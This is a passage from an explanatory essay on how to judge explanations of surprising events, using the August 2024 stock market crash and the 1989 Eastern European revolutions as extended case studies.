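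The size of the carry trade is also uncertain. Aquilina and colleagues put it at roughly $250 billion, but their indicators range from $14 billion, for bets against the yen in futures markets, to $500 billion, for a broad measure that includes many other investments. They also report that exchange rates moved no more than in earlier carry-trade crashes, and that volatility rose much less in currencies than in shares. These findings count against the repayment of yen loans as the main cause, since one would expect that to disturb currency markets most.

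### Why the VIX reached 66

The explanation for the VIX is more technical. The VIX is an average of the prices of options on the S&P 500, and most of the options that matter here are puts. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it insures against a fall. For each option, dealers quote a bid, at which they will buy, and a higher ask, at which they will sell. The VIX uses the midpoint between these quotes, whether or not anyone trades.

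Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, a later BIS bulletin, show with a cheap option how much this can matter:

| | Bid | Ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 cents | 15 cents | 10 cents |
| Both prices rise equally | 10 cents | 20 cents | 15 cents |
| The dealer also widens the gap | 10 cents | 30 cents | 20 cents |

The wider gap doubles the increase in the midpoint. The VIX formula amplifies this effect because it weights each option by the inverse square of its exercise price. A put that pays out only if the index falls by more than 20% therefore gets about 1.6 times the weight of an option at the current price (1/0.8²). Such puts are cheap and seldom traded.

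Before the US market opened on 5 August, the gap between bid and ask prices for far out-of-the-money puts was up to ten times as wide as on other days. For some, it exceeded 80% of the midpoint, compared with about 25% normally. Puts accounted for about 86% of the jump in the VIX. Yet hardly more of them were traded than on other mornings, and VIX futures, which trade much more heavily, rose far less than the VIX. Once the market opened and trading picked up, the gaps narrowed, and the VIX ended the day at about 39, having lost nearly two thirds of its rise.

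Todorov and Vilkov also examine three rival explanations. One is that funds that bet on the VIX were responsible, as they had been in February 2018 for what was then its largest one-day jump, but those funds had smaller positions in 2024. Some commentators blamed traders who had bet that the shares in the index would move independently of one another. Closing those bets would have required large purchases of index options, but the trading records show none. Dealers' hedging could have amplified the market's swings, but their positions that day gave them reason to buy as the market fell, which would have dampened the swings.

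The two bulletins disagree about whether investors pushed up the VIX by buying protection. Aquilina and colleagues, writing in August, thought they had, through purchases of options and VIX futures. Todorov and Vilkov found no unusual volume of option trades before the opening, though they think dealers widened their quotes because they expected a rush of buyers. Dealers had already sold more than 300,000 puts by Friday's close and were reluctant to sell many more. Todorov and Vilkov call their assessment tentative. The 86% is the share of the jump that came from puts, and it doesn't show how much came from wider quotes, because some of the rise in put prices was a reasonable response to a frightening morning.

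So the fall in Tokyo and the jump in the VIX are separate target events that need different explanations, although the first helped to cause the second. Heavy borrowing may explain why the TOPIX fell 12% rather than 3%. It explains much less about why the VIX reached 66 rather than 39, because that difference depends on how dealers set quotes when there is very little trading. Anyone who took 66 to mean that investors were as afraid as in 2008 was trying to explain a level of fear that probably did not occur.

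The VIX reading of 66 cannot have caused that day's fall in Tokyo, because trading there ended at 2 a.m. New York time and calculation of the VIX starts at 3.15 a.m. Rising volatility can cause selling, which causes more volatility. But a causal graph has no loops, so it has to show each round as a separate event with its own time.

### Eight thousand jumps

One day cannot show whether next-day explanations are generally reliable. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021, revised 2025) collects newspaper explanations for 8,049 days of sharp rises or falls in the national stock markets of 19 countries. For the United States, the threshold was 2.5%, which gave 1,179 jumps between 1900 and 2023. These jumps make up 3.5% of trading days but account for half of the variation in daily returns, measured by squared returns.

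More than 45 trained readers went through articles published before the market reopened. Assistants first had to pass a test on 50 articles that the researchers had already classified. For each jump, the readers put the journalist's main reason into one of 17 categories, such as economic news, company profits, monetary policy or "Unknown & No Explanation". They also recorded how confident the journalist sounded. If an article gave a secondary reason, the main reason received a weight of three quarters and the secondary reason one quarter.

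In the US since 1900, newspapers have given no identifiable reason for 17% of jumps. This share fell from about 35% some 90 years ago to about 10% in recent decades. Baker and colleagues attribute the decline to better economic statistics, cheaper information and more professional reporting. Journalists may also have become less willing to admit that they don't know, but other signs of clarity improved too, including agreement among readers about the reason.

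On 26 December 2018 the US market rose 5%. The *Wall Street Journal* said that traders were "scratching their heads", the *New York Times* credited strong holiday shopping, and the *Los Angeles Times* gave three explanations, including a report that a US delegation would travel to China. Such disagreements are common. For jumps since 1980, two readings of *Wall Street Journal* articles agreed on the category 78% of the time. Agreement fell to 58% when the readings could come from different newspapers, compared with 19% for random choice. Some of the disagreement comes from how people read the articles. In *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (Schmidt, Lange and colleagues, 2025), experts extracted causal claims from newspaper articles about inflation, and their results differed notably.

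Baker and colleagues also took a small random sample of days without a jump. Newspapers gave a reason for the day's movement in 57% of these cases, compared with about 90% for jumps between 1945 and 2019. A newspaper explanation is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual happened.

The researchers tested the classifications in several ways. Jumps that newspapers linked to monetary policy were more common on the day of, and the day after, a meeting of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Jumps linked to elections were more common after elections. These checks show that the classifications are not random, but the classifications would also pass if journalists simply blamed the day's biggest news.

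Another check used share prices in particular industries. When a newspaper attributed a rise to a likely rescue of the banks, for example, bank shares should have risen more than the market, and on such days they did. This is better evidence, but journalists could see which shares had moved most before they wrote their explanations. They could not have known the third result in advance. Over the two weeks after a jump, markets were considerably calmer if newspapers had attributed the jump to monetary policy than if they had given another reason. The classifications therefore contain information about the kind of day it was, but they don't establish the cause, since a central bank's announcement might calm the market without having caused the jump.

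### How little the news accounts for

None of these checks shows that the news was important enough to move the market as far as it did. Baker and colleagues call this a separate question and do not address it. Cutler, Poterba and Summers tried to answer it in *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1988, published in a journal in 1989).

They first measured economic news as the difference between each month's figures for dividends, industrial production, inflation and other measures and what earlier figures predicted. This news explained about a fifth of the variance in monthly US share returns between 1926 and 1985. Looser methods that let later figures count as news raised this to about a third.

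They then looked at 49 major events between 1941 and 1987 that the *New York Times* had made its lead story and reported as important to investors. The market fell 4.4% on the first trading day after the attack on Pearl Harbor and 6.6% after President Eisenhower's heart attack. But the average movement for all the events was only 1.5%, up or down, compared with 0.6% on an ordinary day. Each event contributed about as much variance as 6.4 ordinary days, so the 49 together contributed as much as about 315. The period had some 12,000 trading days, so even these events account for less than 3% of the total variance.

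Finally, Cutler and colleagues took the 50 largest daily movements in share prices since 1946 and looked up how the *New York Times* had explained them. For the largest, the crash of 19 October 1987, in which the index lost 20%, the newspaper cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit. For a fall of 6.7% in September 1946, it reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices." On most of the 50 days, the news it cited was not especially important. Cutler and colleagues concluded that public news about companies' real value could hardly explain even half of the variance in share prices. The rest might be due to news that investors saw but that left no trace in statistics or the press. Cutler and colleagues doubted this explanation, but noted that nobody could refute it.

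Bradford Cornell repeated the exercise for the 50 largest movements between 1988 and 2012. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, Cornell found it, if anything, harder to find news sufficient to explain them, apart from a few cases such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fourteen of the 50 occurred in pairs on consecutive days, and in nearly all of these pairs the second movement reversed the first. If a large fall reflects a new view of companies' long-term profits, it is odd for investors to abandon that view the next day.

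Studies that measure news better find that it explains more of the movement in share prices. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2013), in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, used software to separate reports about identifiable events at a company from other articles that mention it. Compared with days without news, the variance of the company's share returns was 120% higher on days with identifiable news, but only 20% higher on days with just the other articles. Prices tended to reverse after extreme movements with no news, and to continue in the same direction after those with identifiable news. Frydman, Goldberg and Mangee (2015), in *New Evidence for the Present-Value Model of Stock Prices*, go further, concluding that news about fundamentals, such as dividends and interest rates, largely drives share prices. The rapid recovery in August 2024 looks more like the reversals Boudoukh and colleagues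 found after movements without news, if their result for single companies also applies to whole markets.

### Explaining the size of a fall

A journalist who names a cause usually explains why the market fell, while the reader wants to know why it fell so far. The explanation score separates the two. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic:

| Target event | Probability on any day | Probability after a weak jobs report | Explanation score of the report |
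|---|---|---|---|
| The index falls | 1 in 2 | 4 in 5 | 0.68 |
| The index falls by 12% or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 |

The report explains the direction well and the size badly, even though it makes the large fall ten times as likely. It could not do much better, because the frequencies alone limit the score, as they did in the homelessness story. If weak reports come four times a year, or after about one trading day in 62, at most one in 160 can lead to a crash, which caps the score at 0.45. A good explanation of the crash has to include something rarer than a weak jobs report. (This is the threshold test from the example of rainfall and the river, with the threshold set at the size of the actual fall.)

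Someone might reply that several moderate causes coincided. Whether that is more likely than a single large cause depends on how often each cause takes extreme values. If two independent, normally distributed causes add up to the day's movement, large values of each become rare so quickly that a total of 6 standard deviations is about 8,000 times as likely to consist of roughly 3 and 3 as of roughly 6 and 0. An extreme total then usually means that both causes were fairly extreme.

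The opposite holds if the causes have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose that each cause exceeds any size x, from 1 upwards, with probability 1/x³. A total of 20 is then about 770 times as likely to consist of roughly 19 and 1 as of roughly 10 and 10. In the boundary case, the exponential distribution, every split of the total is equally likely.

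Mathematicians call the second pattern the principle of a single big jump. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) describes it for a family of distributions that includes both kinds. As the total grows, either each of the two causes contributes half of it, or one contributes almost all of it. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that one large term can also dominate without heavy tails, so the boundary is less clear in general.

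Haghighat and Janzing prefer explanations with few root causes. For a day chosen because it was the most extreme of many, they therefore relax this preference only if the causes have thin tails. They suggest looking for a common cause if several normally independent mechanisms changed at the same time.

In August 2024 selling led to more selling, so the effects of the causes did not simply add up. Suppose that each 1% fall forces sales that push prices down by a further r%, which force more sales, and so on. An initial fall of s then grows to s/(1 − r). A fall of 2.4% becomes 4.8% if r is 0.5, and 12% if r is 0.8. A modest increase in how much investors have borrowed can therefore turn a bad day into a crash, even if the news is the same.

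Cutler and colleagues had called for research on mechanisms of this kind, which turn small shocks into large movements. If the BIS account is right, the jobs report and the rate rise mainly explain when the fall came, and the borrowing explains most of its size. But the borrowing had built up over months, so a journalist looking for what had changed since Friday could easily miss it.

### When a false story fits better

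People who explain a market fall afterwards can choose among many stories, and some of these people have something to sell. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a persuader who cannot change the facts but can propose a way to interpret them. The listener adopts the available interpretation that makes the known facts most probable.

In their main example, an entrepreneur has started five companies, of which the first two failed and the last three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely a sixth is to succeed, and at first considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally probable. In fact, the same unknown rate θ applied to all five companies, so the probability of the entrepreneur's record is the average of (1 − θ)²θ³ over all values of θ, which is 1/60, or about 1.7%. The investor should expect the sixth company to succeed with probability 4/7, or about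 57%.

The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. The probability of two failures under one unknown rate is 1/3, and the probability of three successes under a different unknown rate is 1/4, so the probability of both is 1/12, or 8.3%. The facts are five times as probable under this false story as under the true one, so the investor believes the false story and expects the sixth company to succeed with probability 80%.

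More data may not help, because a longer record has more points at which something could have changed. Competition between persuaders may not help either, because it favours stories that fit the past more closely, and the story that fits best is one in which everything that happened was bound to happen. The listener learns nothing from such a story, because events that would have happened whatever else was true are not evidence about anything else. A story that fits very well therefore cannot change beliefs much, which limits what persuaders can achieve.

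The investor in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example makes two avoidable mistakes, ignoring how plausible each story was beforehand and ignoring that the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the results. If the change came after the first, second, third or fourth company, the probability of the record is 2.5%, 8.3%, 2.8% or 1.7% respectively. If the investor considers all four turning points equally likely in advance, the record has an average probability of 3.8% under the claim that "something changed", only 2.3 times its probability under the true story. If such changes happen to one entrepreneur in ten, the probability that one happened here is about 20%.

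Stating the story before the facts are known has the same effect, since the persuader then cannot pick the best turning point. Schwartzstein and Sunderam mention preregistration in this context. But the persuader has to commit to one story, because a commentator who has one explanation ready for a rise and another for a fall has predicted neither. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies persuaders who can prepare several interpretations without knowing what their audience will observe.

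New data also help expose a story fitted to old data. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) explains that a model adjusted to one sample picks up that sample's accidental features, so it rarely fits another sample as well. A theory that has explained only the cases it was built on deserves less credit than one that has predicted new cases.

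Another safeguard is to test individual links of a story instead of its overall fit. In the model of *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a persuader can show that a causal link is false, and the audience then never returns to that story. Competition can lead to the truth in this model, provided that someone benefits from exposing each false link. Todorov and Vilkov did something similar for the VIX when they checked whether traders had bought the options that one rival story required. They could reject that story without having a better one about the whole day.

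### The yen in other episodes

If borrowed yen explain the fall of August 2024, they should also help explain other cases. Aquilina and colleagues say it is well established that investors unwind carry trades when volatility jumps. That supports part of the mechanism, but it does not show whether the unwinding causes the volatility or follows from it. In a smaller episode on 24 July 2024, the yen rose sharply, some investors closed carry trades, and technology shares lost about $1 trillion. The general fall came almost two weeks later.

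The Bank of Japan raised interest rates again in January and December 2025, and the TOPIX did not fall by anything like 12% in the days that followed either time. This refutes the short version of the explanation, in which a Japanese rate rise is enough by itself to make the world's stock markets crash. The BIS account could still be right, because it also requires heavy borrowing and a jump in volatility.

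In April 2025 the S&P 500 lost more than 10% in two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, and it rose by more than 9% on the day he suspended most of them. The yen rose during that fall too. Because the news was large and the market reversed when the policy did, tariffs are a much better explanation than yen loans, although forced selling may have added to the losses. A rising yen and falling shares can therefore occur together when something else is the main cause.

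Anyone who blames the yen for a market fall in 2026 should be able to show that yen borrowing was high beforehand, that the yen began to rise before most of the selling, and that the assets carry traders favour fell more than similar assets they do not hold. It would be better to also state in advance how large a rise in the yen should bring shares down, and then count every rise of that size, including those not followed by a fall in shares.

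## The revolutions of 1989: explaining what almost nobody predicted

Hardly anyone expected the communist governments of Eastern Europe to fall, so hardly anyone stated in advance what would bring them down. In January 1989 Erich Honecker, the leader of East Germany, said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years. Honecker lost office in October, and the Wall opened on 9 November. By the end of the year, communist rule was also over or ending in Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania.

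In February and March 1990, at the economist Timur Kuran's request, the Allensbach polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) reports that only 5% answered yes, another 18% answered "yes, but not that fast", and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Hindsight bias should have led people to exaggerate how much they had foreseen, so the true level of surprise may have been even higher. However, the question combined surprise at the revolution with surprise that it was peaceful, so someone who had expected a violent revolution could also have been surprised.

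People with better information also failed to predict what happened. The Czech playwright Václav Havel was under arrest on 27 October. On 10 December, when his allies nominated him for president, he thought it out of the question that the existing parliament would elect him. It elected him unanimously 19 days later, as Havel told the US Congress in a speech reprinted in *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991*. In *The year that changed everything*, Baker recalls working for a firm whose business was forecasting such events in the region, and failing to predict this one.

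A few people did sense a change. In West German polls reproduced by the German Historical Institute, the share of respondents who expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future rose from 7% in 1983 to 23% in 1989.

### Causes that had been there for years

Explanations followed immediately. In December 1989, the Los Angeles Times' *The Curtain Rises* described an economic system in advanced collapse and a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had made it possible to say so openly. Chirot, in *What happened in Eastern Europe*, also stresses the economy. Planners measured success by gross output, so factories neglected spare parts and then ran short of them. Others credited Western television or civic groups such as the Polish trade union Solidarity.

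People tend to favour the cause closest to them. According to The New York Review of Books, Poles and Catholics tend to emphasise the Polish pope, while Germans and Hungarians single out the Hungarian reformers who let East Germans escape through Hungary's border. The historian Lukes thinks the usual accounts give too much credit to the regimes' opponents and too little to the rulers, who may have unintentionally helped cause their own fall.

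Most of these conditions were years old by 1989. Suppose East Germany's economy had been failing for the last 10 of the state's 40 years, and the regime could have fallen in any month. The base rate of its fall was then 1 in 480 months, or 1 in 120 counting only the months of economic failure. The failing economy's explanation score is 1 − log(1/120)/log(1/480), or about 0.22. The economy may explain why East Germany fell and West Germany did not, but it hardly explains why it happened in 1989 rather than 1984.

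Gorbachev is a better candidate, because Soviet policy did change. *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* argues that popular opposition had long been intense almost everywhere in the region, as the uprisings of 1953 and 1956 and the rise of Solidarity in 1980 showed. On this view, 1989 was different because Moscow no longer propped up its allies. But Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union since 1985, and East Germans who knew about the new policy were still surprised by what followed.

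### Kuran's thresholds

Kuran's explanation starts from what he calls preference falsification, which is publicly expressing a political preference one does not hold. Havel had written about a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in the shop window to avoid trouble, not out of conviction. If everybody falsifies their preferences this way, the government looks popular, and each opponent thinks that few others feel the same way.

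Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, turns this into a model. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition, and let S be the share of the population that openly supports the opposition. The person compares two sums:

- siding with the opposition: F(S) + N(x)
- siding with the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

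F and f stand for the rewards of belonging to each side, which grow with the number of people on that side. N stands for the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. The person's hopes for the country don't appear in either sum, because one individual has almost no influence on the outcome.

As S grows, the first sum rises and the second falls, so each person has a threshold, the size of opposition at which they join it. In the simplest version, where F(S) = S, f(1 − S) = 1 − S and N(x) = x, the threshold is 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.8 joins once 20% of the population has done so. If the government doubles the rewards for supporting it, the same person joins only once 47% have. A change in policy can therefore move thresholds even if private opinion stays the same.

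The 1991 article illustrates the consequences with two slightly different societies of ten people each. The table gives each person's threshold as a percentage.

| | Thresholds | Opposition settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Society A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| A, after one person changes | 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| Society B | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
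| B, after the same change | 0, **10**, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |

In society A, the first person protests whatever the others do. That puts the opposition at 10%, which is too small for anyone else to join. Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter at a ministry, and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She throws an egg at the country's leader during a rally, which brings the opposition to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, which brings it to 30%. The fourth then joins, and so on until only the last person still supports the government.

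In society B, the same woman throws the same egg, but nobody else joins because the third person is waiting for the opposition to reach 30%. The two societies would look almost the same in a survey, since the average threshold after the egg is 46 in A and 47 in B. Yet the opposition is 90% of A and 20% of B.

The egg is a poor explanation of the revolution in A because, like the slammed door that brought down the picture, it was necessary on this occasion but usually has no such effect. The unusual arrangement of thresholds explains more, but nobody could see it beforehand.

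The model also explains why the revolution looks inevitable afterwards. People who joined late have reason to claim that they had always opposed the regime, and real opponents can finally say so. Historians then find discontent wherever they look. Kuran writes that "almost any writer with a modicum of imagination" can use these newly revealed conflicts to explain the revolution by almost any social theory.

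### Does predicting surprise rule anything out?

Kuran concludes that revolutions will continue to surprise us. The claim is odd because every unforeseen revolution seems to confirm it. Kuran also chose his cases because they were unexpected, which he compares to medical research on why apparently healthy people die of heart attacks. This is a sensible way to look for a mechanism, but it can't show how often revolutions come as a surprise.

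The claim rules out any method that regularly predicts the timing of revolutions. But many rival theories rule this out too. If revolutions depended on the weather or on a dictator's health, they would be just as hard to predict.

In 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* held a symposium on prediction in the social sciences. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, defended his view there by arguing that forecasters cannot observe what people conceal. Randall Collins disagreed and cited his own forecast as evidence. In 1980 he had used geopolitical theory to argue that the Soviet Union had too many enemies and too much territory for its resources, and that it would lose its empire.

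Collins's successful prediction counts for more than an explanation written in 1990, because he could not have fitted it to the outcome. However, he predicted a decline over decades, while Kuran denied that anyone could predict the month in which crowds would fill the streets. Both could be right, because a long decline can be predictable even if the timing of the protests is not.

Charles Tilly rejected the search for a single model of revolution. He thought that few political processes repeat as wholes, but that the same causes recur in different combinations and orders. He therefore argued that researchers should reconstruct the sequence of events and explain the links between them. Alejandro Portes observed that sociologists had explained revolutions persuasively in retrospect but had been much worse at anticipating them.

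Hempel would have sided with Collins, since he held that an adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Kuran's model meets this condition only partly. Anyone who knew all ten thresholds could predict the revolution in society A with certainty, so the model does contain a general claim from which the event follows. But forecasters don't know the thresholds, and if researchers can choose them after the event, they can fit the model equally well to a revolution, a small protest or continued calm. To test the model, they need evidence about its parts.

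### Measuring what people hide

One part of Kuran's account is the gap between public and private opinion, which a secret ballot can reveal. In June 1989 the Polish government allowed a partly free election, and Solidarity's candidates won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. The East German communists, under a new name, won 16% of the vote in the free election of March 1990. Both results fit the account, although the East German one may partly reflect people who changed their minds during the revolution.

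Some evidence existed even earlier, in opinion research that the governments commissioned but kept secret. According to *Now out of Never*, each issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin of survey results carried the warning that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". A youth research institute in Leipzig found that about half of East German apprentices identified strongly with their country in 1985, but less than a fifth did by the autumn of 1989. So opinion had changed as well as being hidden, and the rulers had figures that could have shown them the change.

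Thresholds are much harder to measure than opinions, because people may not know what they would do if 50,000 others were marching. Asking them afterwards is not much more reliable. The sociologist Opp uses surveys from 1990 to argue that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime, but the political scientist Lohmann considers the data inadequate. Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment on memory gives one reason to doubt such surveys, since people who know that a protest succeeded tend to remember having been more confident than they were.

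The model's central assumption is that people become more willing to protest when they expect more people to join them. Davide Cantoni and three other economists tested this in Hong Kong before the annual democracy march of 1 July 2016. They asked more than 1,200 students to estimate how many fellow students would take part, and then told a randomly chosen group how many actually planned to. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march, and those who learned it would be lower became more likely to.

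This is the opposite of a bandwagon, perhaps because the students reasoned that a large march could do without them. The result shows that the bandwagon assumption can fail. It does not refute Kuran's account of East Germany, because the Hong Kong march was legal and fairly safe at the time, so a bigger crowd offered little extra protection. But it does show that his explanation needs independent evidence of danger as well as of discontent.

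### Other uprisings

Revolutions before 1989 also came as a surprise. Kuran's earlier article describes the fall of the Russian monarchy in 1917. Three days before it fell, the British ambassador reported, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious". In December 1978, a month before the Shah of Iran fled, aides to the exiled Ayatollah Khomeini were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

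The Arab uprisings of 2011 also seemed to fit the theory, because they began suddenly, spread quickly between countries and had no strong organised opposition at first (Slee 2012, *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*). According to a popular version of the theory, social media made such uprisings more likely by letting people discover how many others shared their views.

Later cases fit less well. In Belarus in 2020, hundreds of thousands of people marched against President Lukashenko after a disputed election. Nobody could still have believed that the opposition was tiny, yet Lukashenko remained in power because the security forces stayed loyal. This suggests that revealing hidden opposition is not enough to bring down a government. In Nepal in September 2025, the prime minister resigned on the second day of mass protests that few had foreseen, but Nepalis had been openly criticising their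 politicians for years. Nepal's case suggests that a government can fall suddenly even when people have not hidden much of their opposition.

Thresholds can still explain the speed in Nepal, because people who wait for others to act first need not be hiding their opinions. The bandwagon is therefore the part of Kuran's explanation that generalises best. Preference falsification seems to matter mainly under governments that punish dissent.

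### A test of the television explanation

Many people believed that Western broadcasts had helped bring about the revolutions. In the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Freedom Over the Airwaves* (2015), one contributor recalls visiting Poland in 1971, when a member of the communist party's Central Committee confided that his colleagues all listened to Radio Free Europe every day. But the book also acknowledges that the effect of Western radio is hard to measure, and that the size of the audience is not enough to establish it.

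Geography allowed a comparison between East Germans with and without West German television. Most could watch it, but the signal did not reach the far north-east or the area around Dresden, which other East Germans called the "Valley of the Clueless". The comparison resembled an experiment because reception depended on hills and distance, not on people's political choices.

In a 2011 study, the political scientist Holger Lutz Kern matched districts without West German television to similar districts that had it, and compared how protests spread in the two groups in autumn 1989. If television had spread the protests by showing them, they should have started earlier or grown larger where people could watch. Kern found no evidence that television affected how quickly or how deeply they spread.

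More surprisingly, an earlier study by Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that West German television seemed to have made viewers in East Germany more satisfied with life there and more supportive of the regime. They estimated this effect using formerly secret East German surveys and the same differences in reception. They think people watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under communism easier to bear.

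Kern's result counts against the claim that television determined where people protested. It is weaker evidence about whether the revolution would have happened without television. If protesters in Leipzig took courage from Western broadcasts, and people in Dresden then heard about Leipzig by radio or telephone, television would have influenced both places and the comparison would show no difference. Local events could also have hidden an effect of television. On 4 October, for example, trains carrying East German refugees from Prague passed through Dresden, and thousands of people fought with police around the station.

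### Process tracing

Kern could compare more than a hundred districts, but the East German revolution as a whole is a single case. Political scientists who study single cases use process tracing, which means looking within the case for the evidence we should find if each explanation were true. In a 1997 guide for students, Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by two properties, certainty and uniqueness. Evidence is certain if we would confidently expect to find it under the explanation, and unique if we would not expect to find it under any rival explanation.

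Evidence can be certain, unique, both or neither, which gives four tests. A hoop test uses evidence that is certain but not unique. A murder suspect must have been in town, but so were many other people, so failing the test clears the suspect, while passing it proves little. A smoking-gun test uses evidence that is unique but not certain. Finding the suspect with the gun strongly suggests guilt, but most murderers avoid being caught that way. Evidence that is both certain and unique gives a doubly decisive test, and evidence that is neither gives what Van Evera called a straw in the wind.

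Later writers, including Andrew Bennett, expressed the tests as likelihood ratios. The probabilities in this table are illustrative:

| Test | P(evidence) if the explanation is true | P(evidence) if a rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
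| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 0.05 |

The last column gives the ratio of the probabilities of not finding the evidence, which for the hoop test is 0.05/0.50. The new odds on the explanation are the old odds multiplied by the appropriate ratio. The test names mark regions on a continuous scale, and real evidence can fall anywhere between them.

The survey of East Germans is a weak test of Kuran's explanation. If people had hidden their opposition from one another, we would expect most of them to be surprised. But most would also have been surprised if everyone had known about the opposition and only Gorbachev's decision not to intervene was unexpected. If the probability of the survey result is 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.6 under the second, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

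The march in Leipzig on 9 October is a better test. About 70,000 people took part, far more than in the previous weeks. One explanation is that they marched because they had already concluded that nobody would shoot, while Kuran's is that they marched because so many others did, although it was still dangerous. The two explanations predict different levels of fear among people that day.

There is good evidence that many were afraid. Three days earlier a local newspaper had printed a letter from a militia commander who threatened to defend socialism with weapons if necessary, and rumours spread that hospitals were stocking up on blood. Suppose the probability of such widespread fear was 0.6 if Kuran's explanation is correct and 0.2 if the other is. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so someone who began with even odds should give Kuran's explanation a probability of 0.75.

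The figures are guesses, and another analyst might put the ratio at 2 or 5, but writing them down at least shows where two analysts disagree. The evidence also counts only against the claim that the marchers had lost their fear. Soviet policy could instead have made the rulers unwilling to order a massacre without Moscow's support. That explanation is compatible with Kuran's, because the thresholds would explain why the crowd grew and Soviet policy would explain why nobody stopped it.

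### Can a story explain?

Some events of 1989 seem to need a narrative explanation. On the evening of 9 November, an East German official, Günter Schabowski, told a press conference that citizens could travel abroad under new rules. When a journalist asked when the rules took effect, Schabowski, who had not been at the meeting where they were discussed, said immediately. The government had planned to start the next day and to require applications. West German television reported that the border was open. Crowds gathered at the crossings, and guards without clear orders eventually let them through.

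Hempel argued in 1942 that historical accounts like this are only sketches of explanations, incomplete until someone adds the general laws that connect the events. Farrell (2024) defends such accounts in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*. She first rejects the idea that a story explains events because it is consistent. Every scientific hypothesis has to be consistent, so consistency is a reason to consider a story but not to believe it.

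Other defenders have linked narrative to contingency. Ereshefsky and Turner's *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) recounts that the philosopher John Beatty thinks narratives are especially good at representing events that might not have happened. Farrell objects that this doesn't distinguish narratives from other causal explanations. Somebody might not have put a piece of copper into acid, but we don't need a narrative to explain why it dissolved.

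Farrell's own criterion is stability, which means that a causal relationship holds under many different background conditions. The acid dissolves the copper in almost any conditions, so naming the cause is enough to explain the result. The relationship between a crisis in East Germany and the opening of the Wall on one particular night is unstable, because a slightly different press conference could have kept the Wall closed that night. When a relationship is unstable, a narrative explanation fills in the events between the first cause and the single outcome. Farrell considers this an ordinary causal explanation that takes the form of a story because of the kind of event it explains.

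Farrell proposes three ways to evaluate such an explanation:

1. How much do the events in the story raise the probability of the outcome?
2. How good is the evidence that these events happened?
3. How good is the evidence that each one causes the next?

Evidence can support either the second or the third without supporting the other. Farrell's main example is the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy's theory that human intelligence evolved after our ancestors began to raise their children cooperatively. Studies of living monkeys can support the claim that cooperative breeding makes animals more willing to share food, but they can't show that our ancestors bred cooperatively at the right time. The Wall is the opposite case, because recordings prove that Schabowski spoke those words, while the claim that they drew the crowds depends on what people said about their reasons and on the order of events.

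Farrell holds that a more detailed story is often better, provided the evidence supports it, because each added event raises the probability of the outcome given everything in the story. This reasoning exposes a weakness in the first criterion, because it takes all the events as given. Haghighat and Janzing avoid this problem by limiting the number of root causes.

Suppose that the chance of the Wall opening on any one night was 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that after Schabowski's mistake, there was an even chance that television would report an open border, then an even chance that large crowds would come, and then an even chance that the guards would have no clear orders. If all this happened, the probability of the Wall opening was 0.9. An explanation that takes all four events as given scores 0.99. If the mistake is the only root cause, the probability of the rest is 0.5³ × 0.9, or 11%,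 and the pathway score is 0.76. This is still a good score, because a rare mistake explains a rare event well, but it no longer includes credit for events the explanation did not explain.

Hempel's objection is also weaker once the story consists of separate links. The story then depends on small general claims, such as that people who want to leave a country go to the border when they hear it is open, and doesn't need a law about press conferences that end dictatorships. When Hungary had opened its border to East Germans two months earlier, thousands of them crossed within days. If they had stayed at home, that would have been a reason to doubt the story about Schabowski.

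## Microcephaly in Brazil, 2015–2016: how evidence singled out Zika virus

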